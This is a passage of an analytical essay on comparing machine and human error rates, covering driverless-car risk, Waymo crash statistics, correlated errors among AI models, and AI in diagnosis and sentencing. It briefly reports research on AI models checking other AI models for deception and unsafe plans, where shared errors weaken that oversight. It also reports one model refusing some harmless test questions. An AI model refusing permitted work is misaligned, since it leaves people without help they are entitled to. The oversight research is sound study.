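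This works less well for a group whose members can't change places with everyone else. A road worker faces the extra danger on every shift and may get little of the benefit. People on the road today are in a similar position if a company exposes them to immature software to make later versions safer.

But regulators usually have options besides allowing the cars as they are or banning them. If a car is dangerous near school buses, its maker can fix the software or keep the cars off bus routes when children are traveling, and the cars will still save most of the lives they would have saved. Someone who cares only about total deaths should want that too. The two sides disagree only when protecting the smaller group would cause more deaths than it prevents. Koopman and Widen accept that limiting risk transfer may reduce the total benefit. That position would be hard to explain to occupants if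 the cars saved ten of them for every extra pedestrian killed, but much easier if they saved eleven for every ten.

### Six criteria in place of one

In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but automated cars cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. This isn't necessarily risk transfer, since pedestrians as a whole are much safer. Koopman and Widen object that the deaths are easy to prevent and that a court would blame a human driver for them. They write that a person who has saved a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". This example also has a basis in fact, since one maker had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

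Companies can also make an error rate look better by counting only the crashes that are legally their fault. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that get hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because they brake for no visible reason. The driver behind gets the blame every time, so the fleet's count of at-fault crashes stays at zero. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that both their at-fault crashes and their total crashes are below the human level.

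They propose six criteria for an acceptably safe computer driver:

1. It has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes no more harm overall than human drivers do in similar conditions and in cars with similar safety equipment.
2. It transfers as little risk as possible, and none on balance to disadvantaged or vulnerable groups.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.
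4. Its maker follows the safety standards that the industry itself has agreed on.
5. Each of its behaviors, taken separately, is free of unreasonable risk, or carries a risk as low as is reasonably practicable.
6. Its maker deals with ethical and equity concerns. These include openness about accidents, clear accountability, and not leaving a test driver or car owner to take the blame for the machine's failures.

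Only the first compares one total with another. A regulator could also use error rates to test the second, third and fifth, but would have to break the rates down by victim, type of conduct and situation. The fourth is included partly because deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen estimate that a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to confirm a prediction about deaths, and a regulator has to decide before then.

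The list is a good guide to what a crash rate can leave out, but requiring a car to meet all six criteria would be harsh. "Almost never" doesn't specify a rate, and human drivers would fail the third criterion by a wide margin. If a car met the other five and would save thousands of lives, the deaths Slotkin attributes to delay would be a strong reason to allow it on the road while its maker worked on the third.

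### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 8,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers. A recruiter at each firm wrongly rejects 5% of them, and the three recruiters' mistakes are independent. The chance that all three reject the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, so only one applicant is likely to be rejected by all three. Then the firms all switch to the same screening program, which wrongly rejects only 3%. The total number of wrongful rejections falls from 1,200 to 720, but because the program rejects the same people at every firm, the number rejected by all three rises from about one to 240.

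These are correlated errors, errors that many deciders make on the same cases. For two deciders with error rates p₁ and p₂, the share of cases that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the two deciders always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study what happens when one AI model checks another. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in as many as 5% if they are not. Knowing the two error rates therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how often a second opinion will fail.

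Human recruiters' errors aren't independent either, since recruiters may share a prejudice or dislike the same gap in a résumé, so we need to compare how correlated the errors are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 questions to AI models and to groups of people drawn from 416 raters. The questions included spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People and models were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but often got different questions right. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. If those correlations also held for deciders who are wrong 5% of the time, a person and a model would both be wrong in 2.2% of cases, and two models in 3.1%. Two independent deciders would both be wrong in 0.25%.

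So a person gives a better second opinion on a model's answer than another model does, though still far from an independent one. This advantage shrank when people worked with a model's help. On questions the model had got wrong, people's accuracy was 37% without help and 21% when they chose from a list of answers the model had suggested.

Other measurements suggest that models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared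 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, which is now old, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

Polling several models is therefore a poor substitute for polling several people. Averaging cancels errors that scatter in different directions, as the underwriters in the previous section showed, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvote the correct one.

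Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably a bad fit for the job, so the gap overstates the harm.

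In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill, and the applicants who found work did better when every firm used the same model. The favored applicants got many offers and could take the job they liked most, and the other firms then moved down their lists. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. So a shared model can help people who have no time to apply everywhere. But firms sharing a model were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters thought best. A lower error rate with shared errors isn't always worse for applicants as a group, but it is worse for those the model wrongly ranks at the bottom, because applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

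### When every car stops

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at about the same time on the streets of Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The police said that no one was hurt and that they suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide.

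A count of injuries would not include what happened that evening. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, said that driverless cars may be safer than people on average but can "still go wrong in completely new ways", as The Next Web (2026) reports. A driver who faints at the wheel blocks one road, but a hundred driverless cars could fail in the same minute and block many.

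The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 had a similar effect for a different reason. By Waymo's account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once that the requests piled up and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. These confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, later complained that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves, Gioino writes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of an earthquake, flood or fire with hundreds of frozen robotaxis in the streets.

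Shared failures also make it harder to learn an error rate from past results. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a large city. A driverless fleet would kill 20 a year in ordinary crashes, but about once in ten years a faulty software update would kill 600 people in a day. That averages 80 deaths a year, which is still better than the human drivers. A regulator looking at the first five years would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no faulty update, and the fleet would then appear to kill 20 people a year. If there had been one, the fleet would appear to kill 140 a year. Neither figure is close to 80, and driving more miles in those five years wouldn't help, because the cars all run the same software. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that such events, including a power failure that knocks out traffic signals, could invalidate forecasts that treat crashes as independent.

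They also acknowledge that the same feature has a large advantage, because a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update with more information about power failures. Nobody can update human drivers this way, so each one has to learn about dark intersections individually.

### Mistakes in unexpected places

People have had a long time to learn how other people make mistakes and to guard against them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the examples of casinos, which rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and surgical teams, which mark the limb they will operate on and count their instruments afterward. Human mistakes usually happen at the edge of what a person knows. They cluster, become more common with fatigue, and are often preceded by signs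 that the person is unsure. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will make several mistakes in a row and will often admit to not knowing the answer.

Some writers argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to generate the claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, checks designed around human weaknesses would catch fewer of its errors.

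Suppose a clerk makes 100 errors a year, 80 of them in the most difficult fifth of the files. A supervisor who rechecks only that fifth and catches every error in it lets 20 through. A machine makes only 60 errors on the same files, but they are spread evenly, so the same supervisor catches 12 and lets 48 through. Although the machine has a lower error rate, the office sends out more than twice as many mistakes. To get the missed errors back down to 20, the office would have to recheck a random two-thirds of the files.

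Schneier and Sanders don't claim that the difference is absolute. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers in an opinion poll. Their essay dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is worth comparing with newer results.

### What an average hides

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made of questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, and put all 544 to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which is 16 correct answers in a row. The same five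 models averaged 86% on this measure.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since any small error rate grows when a model has to succeed 16 times. But an average also doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same tasks each time. Suppose two programs are each right 97% of the time on 100 tasks. One always fails the same three tasks, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any task each time it tries. If both attempt every task 16 times, the first gets 97 tasks right every time, and the second only about 61 (0.97¹⁶ is 0.61). Users of the first program can learn which three tasks not to give it, but users of the second can't rely on it for any single task, however often they have seen it succeed.

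On average, about half of what the real models lost on the stricter measure came from questions they got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from those they got wrong only some of the time. Models with similar averages could also differ greatly in consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

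These results count against Schneier and Sanders on one point and support them on another. The models' mistakes clustered by subject. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and models did best at mathematics, where people did worst. A supervisor who knew this could recheck the images first. But within a group of four nearly identical questions, failures were hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group, it usually failed only one of the four versions and got the other three right on every try. If a person got three versions right, that would be good evidence that they would get the fourth right too.

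Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear from these figures whether the doubt was a useful warning.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than machines. Individual people got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try, even though the selection of questions favored people. The researchers dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people had solved and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They never gave the same person the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Two underwriters can price the same policy very differently, so human consistency might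 not be high.

Finally, an error rate measured in tests may not hold in use if the system runs at a different level of reasoning effort. When Kelly and colleagues turned the reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

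## Evidence from driverless cars

Waymo publishes data on its crashes and driverless miles, and no other American robotaxi company publishes enough to calculate a comparable crash rate. Its record is therefore the best available test of two premises: that a machine's measured error rate is lower than the human one, and that the rate holds when the machine is in use.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

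### Three crashes instead of 58

The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 serious crashes, but doesn't give the two totals alongside it. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives about 58 serious crashes that human drivers would have had, so Waymo had 3. The city figures imply that two of the three were in the San Francisco Bay Area and one was in Phoenix.

The cars had three serious crashes, but could easily have had one or six by chance. Serious crashes are rare and mostly unconnected, so their number should roughly follow a Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for this distance is μ, the chance of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. Three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time if the average were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.62 to 8.77. That is 1% to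 15% of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the 58 is right. If the cars were no safer than the average driver, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be far below one in a billion.

With so few crashes, how the police classify each one matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a fatal crash with a motorcycle in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces another account, from June 2026, of a speeding SUV hitting a Waymo stopped at a red light in nearby Scottsdale. The SUV's driver was hospitalized with serious injuries. Since the Phoenix count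 is one, at least one of these crashes is apparently missing from it, perhaps because the police rated the SUV driver's injuries as less severe. Adding it would change 95% to 93%, and even doubling the overall count to six would leave 90%.

Serious crashes are too rare to support strong conclusions from a single city. Waymo lists Atlanta as having 100% fewer serious crashes, but average drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and 15% of the time they would have had none (e^(−1.9)).

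The 82% figure is much more reliable, because it compares about 183 injury crashes with the 1,024 expected for human drivers. The same kind of calculation puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169 for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light. It is hard to see how a better driver could have avoided most of those rear-end crashes.

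### How Waymo builds the comparison

Robotaxi companies and police departments count crashes differently. Until June 2025, federal rules required the companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a person would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human crash figures come from police reports, which usually require an injury or a minimum amount of damage. Waymo therefore compares only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of data. Since June 2025, its safety page has shown only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), but the counts of minor crashes are still available to download.

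NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32% of crashes in which someone gets hurt. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate with this correction and would be 74% lower without it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so if people fail to report some of those too, those comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

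Another problem is that some crash rates count crashes and others count crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has also crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing that with one crash per 200 miles would make the robotaxi seem to crash twice as often as human drivers, when the rates are the same. On American roads in 2022, the police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so this mistake could make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo avoids it by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

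The human crash rate also has to come from similar roads. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) limit the human figures to the same types of vehicle and road, in the same places. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It can't adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes how many miles people drive at each hour.

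A crash enters the comparison only if something touched the Waymo. Understanding AI describes a crash on a rainy day in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto Highway 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Waymo stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got around it safely, but an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not have counted even on a city street. Police statistics also leave out untouched vehicles, so the rule treats both sides alike, but it favors a car that tends to stop in strange places. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so the omission is probably small.

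### From 736 crashes to 64

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding of 68% fewer crashes, mentioned earlier, provides a separate check. It comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used a different method from Waymo's. The researchers took the crash reports that all the driverless car companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, which left 736.

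The researchers read the description of each of the 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and if they didn't, all three discussed the crash. They kept 159 crashes, including those marked "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles as a fleet.

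| | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymos, every report | 372 | 7.4 |
| Driverless Waymos, crashes a person would report | 64 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, crashes the police recorded | 901,525 | 4.06 |

Before the filtering, Waymo seems to crash almost twice as often as people. Afterward, it crashes less than a third as often.

People often cite a rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles against driverless cars, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. A similar mismatch probably explains the higher figure. The comparison appears to come from a 2015 study of early test cars by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak at the University of Michigan, who tried to make it fair by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate. Teoh and colleagues consider that reasonable, but it works only if people's unreported crashes are about as minor as the crashes on the companies'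 lists. The cars are also more than ten years out of date. The 4.1 is close to the newer human figure of 4.06 only by coincidence, because the newer figure leaves out unreported crashes.

The filtering depends on judgment, so some discarded reports may have belonged in the count. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes over this distance. Its count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 Waymo reports they set aside, or 45%. Across all companies, they noted some sign of police involvement in 16% of the reports they judged too minor. If the same share of Waymo's discarded reports belonged in the count, Waymo would still have about 44% fewer crashes than human drivers.

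Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a lot between cities. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which average drivers would have had 1.9. It is compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

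In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%, but the two comparisons use very different human baselines there. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 1.28, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. After that correction, the two baselines are within about 3% of each other in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The main reason is probably that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive.

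Waymo's higher human baseline for San Francisco is defensible, and probably more accurate, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's overall benchmark, so using the lower baseline there would shrink Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. The choice of human baseline therefore affects the result more than chance does, although Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human rate with either baseline.

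Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so only people outside it could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit. Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%.

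Insurance claims provide a third check that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million miles, and Waymo reports 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was 90%. The small difference between these figures suggests that newer cars don't explain much of Waymo's lead.

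### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Injuries and deaths don't have to fall by the same proportion, so deaths need their own test. Suppose a fleet kills people at a rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). If the fleet is no safer than human drivers, a death-free run becomes a one-in-twenty event when e^(−rn) = 0.05, which means that

n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

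The recent American average is close to 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below that figure.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a lower rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. No test fleet then could have driven that far in a reasonable time, so they concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving alone. Waymo has now driven almost that far, and farther than the 252 million miles required at the 1.19 rate, but not without deaths.

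A seven-car crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, was the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The second was in Tempe, where a Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it and was thrown into the path of another car. No complete public count of fatal crashes runs through June 2026, but by Waymo's own count three crashes involved a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal.

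Average American drivers would have about 3.2 deaths over 271.3 million miles, and they would have two or fewer 37% of the time, so Waymo's two deaths over that distance show very little about whether it is safer. Its death rate is now below the average, though, whereas at 127 million miles the same two deaths put it above.

The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because it mixes up the units as described above. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road. The San Francisco crash counts fully against Waymo, but Waymo's total doesn't include the miles the other six cars had driven. A better comparison uses how often a human driver's car is in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 such cases in 222 billion miles off the freeway, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes instead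 of two.

Two fatal crashes against an expected six is encouraging, but people driving at the average rate would do that well about 6% of the time, or 15% if there was a third fatal crash. With two, the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. The human rate also covers whole metropolitan areas, including fast suburban roads that Waymo may use less. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* repeats an estimate by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Waymo's cars are at least 3.2 times less likely than people to have a fatal crash. That may well be about right, but with only two or three crashes, 3.2 is closer to a best guess than to a minimum.

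Someone could object that Waymo caused neither death, and Zipper agrees. If only deaths it caused counted, Waymo would have none in 271.3 million miles, enough to pass the test at the 1.19 rate but just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But the human rate in both versions of the test includes deaths that no driver caused, such as those of pedestrians who step out without looking, so a fair test would use a lower rate and require more miles.

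More driving will help, though each new death raises the distance required. After two deaths, a fleet needs 529 million miles to show at the same confidence that its death rate is below 1.19 per 100 million miles. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a man died in Dallas when an SUV struck him and threw him about 30 feet into the next lane, where he hit a Waymo. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo had detected him stepping into the road and had slowed from 24 mph to about 5. Police said nobody was at fault. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Over that distance, average drivers would have about 24 deaths and a fleet half as deadly would have about 12, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Waymo agrees it hasn't driven far enough yet to compare deaths separately.

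### New software

Waymo's figures pool every version of its software since the service began. Old versions account for a small share of the miles because the fleet has grown fast, driving about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Pooling is also normal in road safety research, where a study of automatic braking may combine several manufacturers' systems.

A new version of a driverless car's software has no miles on the road when a company installs it. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update and count miles from zero. If regulators followed this strictly, they could probably never compare the cars' death rate with that of human drivers, because no version would stay in use for the hundreds of millions of miles needed.

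Injuries provide a much faster check. Waymo (2026) says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At the rates above, they would have about three injury crashes a week, compared with 15 for human drivers over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week or two, but if it only doubled the injury rate, the company might take a month to notice. An update that raised only the risk of death could go unnoticed for much longer, because even at the average human rate, a fleet of this size would have a death only about every 21 weeks. These checks work only after people have been hurt, so a company also has to test new software before releasing it. Waymo says that its crash record can't establish whether a new version is safe enough, and that it uses separate tests for that.

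Some faults don't show up in crash rates. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Robotics researcher Missy Cummings suggested that a bad software update was the cause. The mistakes continued in Austin after the recall. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo there sent a question about a school bus to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency investigating the incident. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody was hurt, and the incident doesn't count in Waymo's injury crash record in Austin, which shows 84% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The mistake was also partly the remote worker's, so a driverless car's error rate can include human errors.

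### New cities and freeways

Waymo's cars have continued to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers as the company has moved into new cities. Its first report on Atlanta, after 5.4 million miles, showed 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Three months and 3 million miles later, the figure was 87%. Across all five areas, the reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says this consistency helps support the conclusion.

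Waymo's record is a good reason to expect fewer injuries in other warm American cities with similar streets, such as Dallas, where it opened to everyone in August 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The evidence is weaker for Boston or Minneapolis, because none of the five areas gets much snow.

These figures provide almost no evidence about freeways, because neither Waymo's comparison nor Teoh and colleagues' includes them. Even off the freeway, 48% of Waymo's crashes in the second study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A car moving at 65 mph carries nearly seven times as much energy as the same car at 25 mph. Stopping is usually safe for a robotaxi that can't work out what to do on a side street, but it can be the most dangerous choice on a freeway. The problem with construction zones that led to California's ban had also occurred before. TechSpot's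 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report from earlier in the year that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones.

### Other companies' cars

Companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government but not their miles, and only Waymo has published enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a comparable crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. Those cars crashed as rarely as Waymo's if they drove 32 million miles, but as often as the average person in the study if they drove 10 million. The IIHS wants NHTSA to close this gap in reporting, because reading hundreds of crash reports by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

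Crash reports are sometimes uninformative or unavailable. Tesla reported two injury crashes for July 2025 and none from August through mid-March, but Understanding AI found that it redacts the descriptions of what happened. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data.

Waymo's results show that a driverless car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they don't establish the safety of other companies' cars, which use different sensors and software that can fail in different ways.

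### Who can rely on the figures

A person in Phoenix choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi might care most about crashes that set off the airbags in the car they are riding in. Waymo's cars have 92% fewer of these crashes than human-driven cars in Phoenix, and 95% fewer across all areas. That is a strong reason to choose the Waymo, although nobody has published comparable figures for professional taxi drivers, who may be safer than average.

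Officials in the five areas can reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than average drivers do. They can also expect this to continue if they keep watching the injury figures and can act on them. They can't yet tell the public that the cars cause fewer deaths, though it seems likely. An official in a snowy city has good grounds for allowing a trial, but not for letting the cars operate there without one.

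California's Department of Motor Vehicles can use the same evidence to continue allowing Waymo's cars on surface streets, but it needs evidence from freeways to decide whether to allow them there. Waymo could provide some of that evidence without carrying passengers, by testing its cars on closed roads with cones, workers and flashing lights. If Tesla or Zoox applies for permission to expand, it should have to provide evidence from miles driven by its own cars.

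## Evidence from medical diagnosis and the courts

The mistakes of doctors and judges can stay hidden for years, whereas a crash leaves damage that anyone can inspect. A radiologist may clear a mammogram and miss a tumor that nobody finds until the woman feels a lump. A judge who jails a man before his trial never learns what he would have done if released. Researchers therefore have to work out which decisions were errors before they can compare machine and human error rates.

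### When an expert writes the answer key

The cheapest way to score a diagnostic program is to ask an experienced doctor for the right answers. Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal and gets 5% of them wrong. A second radiologist who is equally accurate, but whose mistakes are independent of the first's, will agree with 90.5% of the labels (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A program that is always right will agree with 95%. A program that has learned to copy the first radiologist, including the mistakes, will agree with all the labels, so it will score higher than the program that is always right.

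A similar problem affects tests in which doctors grade a machine's work. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared four programs that write reports on chest X-rays. Between 28% and 67% of the reports were acceptable, depending on the program, according to *AI and Chest X-Rays* (2026), an article from the Radiological Society of North America. These figures can't be compared with a human error rate unless the same graders also mark reports by their colleagues, without knowing who wrote them, because radiologists might well want to change some of those too.

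Biopsies and follow-up provide a better way to check diagnoses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, counted a woman as having cancer only if a tissue test confirmed it, and as healthy only if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. By that standard, the first radiologist to read each scan found 63.7% of the cancers, and two radiologists with a procedure for settling disagreements found 73.9%. However, this method takes two years, and by then the hospital may already be using newer software.

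Courts have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm whether a person reoffended. Researchers usually count a person as having reoffended if the police arrest them again, which leaves out crimes that the police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people. If the police patrol one neighborhood twice as heavily as another, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and a program that rates them as riskier will appear more accurate.

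### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge sees that 60 of them came with relatives who promise to get them to their next hearing, and releases those 60. Six of them (10%) fail to appear. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 16 (40%) would have failed to appear.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants who have the same file and jails the other 40. A program that learns from the court's records has outcomes only for the 60 who were released. It will forecast a 10% risk for everyone with that file and recommend releasing all 100, although the true rate for the whole group is 22%. The judge was right that the 40 were riskier, but will seem to have jailed low-risk people needlessly.

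This is the selective-labels problem. The data include outcomes for only one of the possible decisions, and the people who decided may have had good reasons that weren't recorded. The problem also arises in medicine. If radiologists clear a mammogram that a program has flagged, the woman gets no biopsy, and for the time being nobody can tell whether the program raised a false alarm or detected an early cancer.

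### What a laboratory test takes away

In a reader study, radiologists and a program assess the same set of old scans for research. Researchers often summarize the results with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies in which programs had an AUC of 0.87 on ordinary mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists in reader studies. But when researchers compared the programs with the readings radiologists had made of consecutive patients during routine screening, the two performed about equally.

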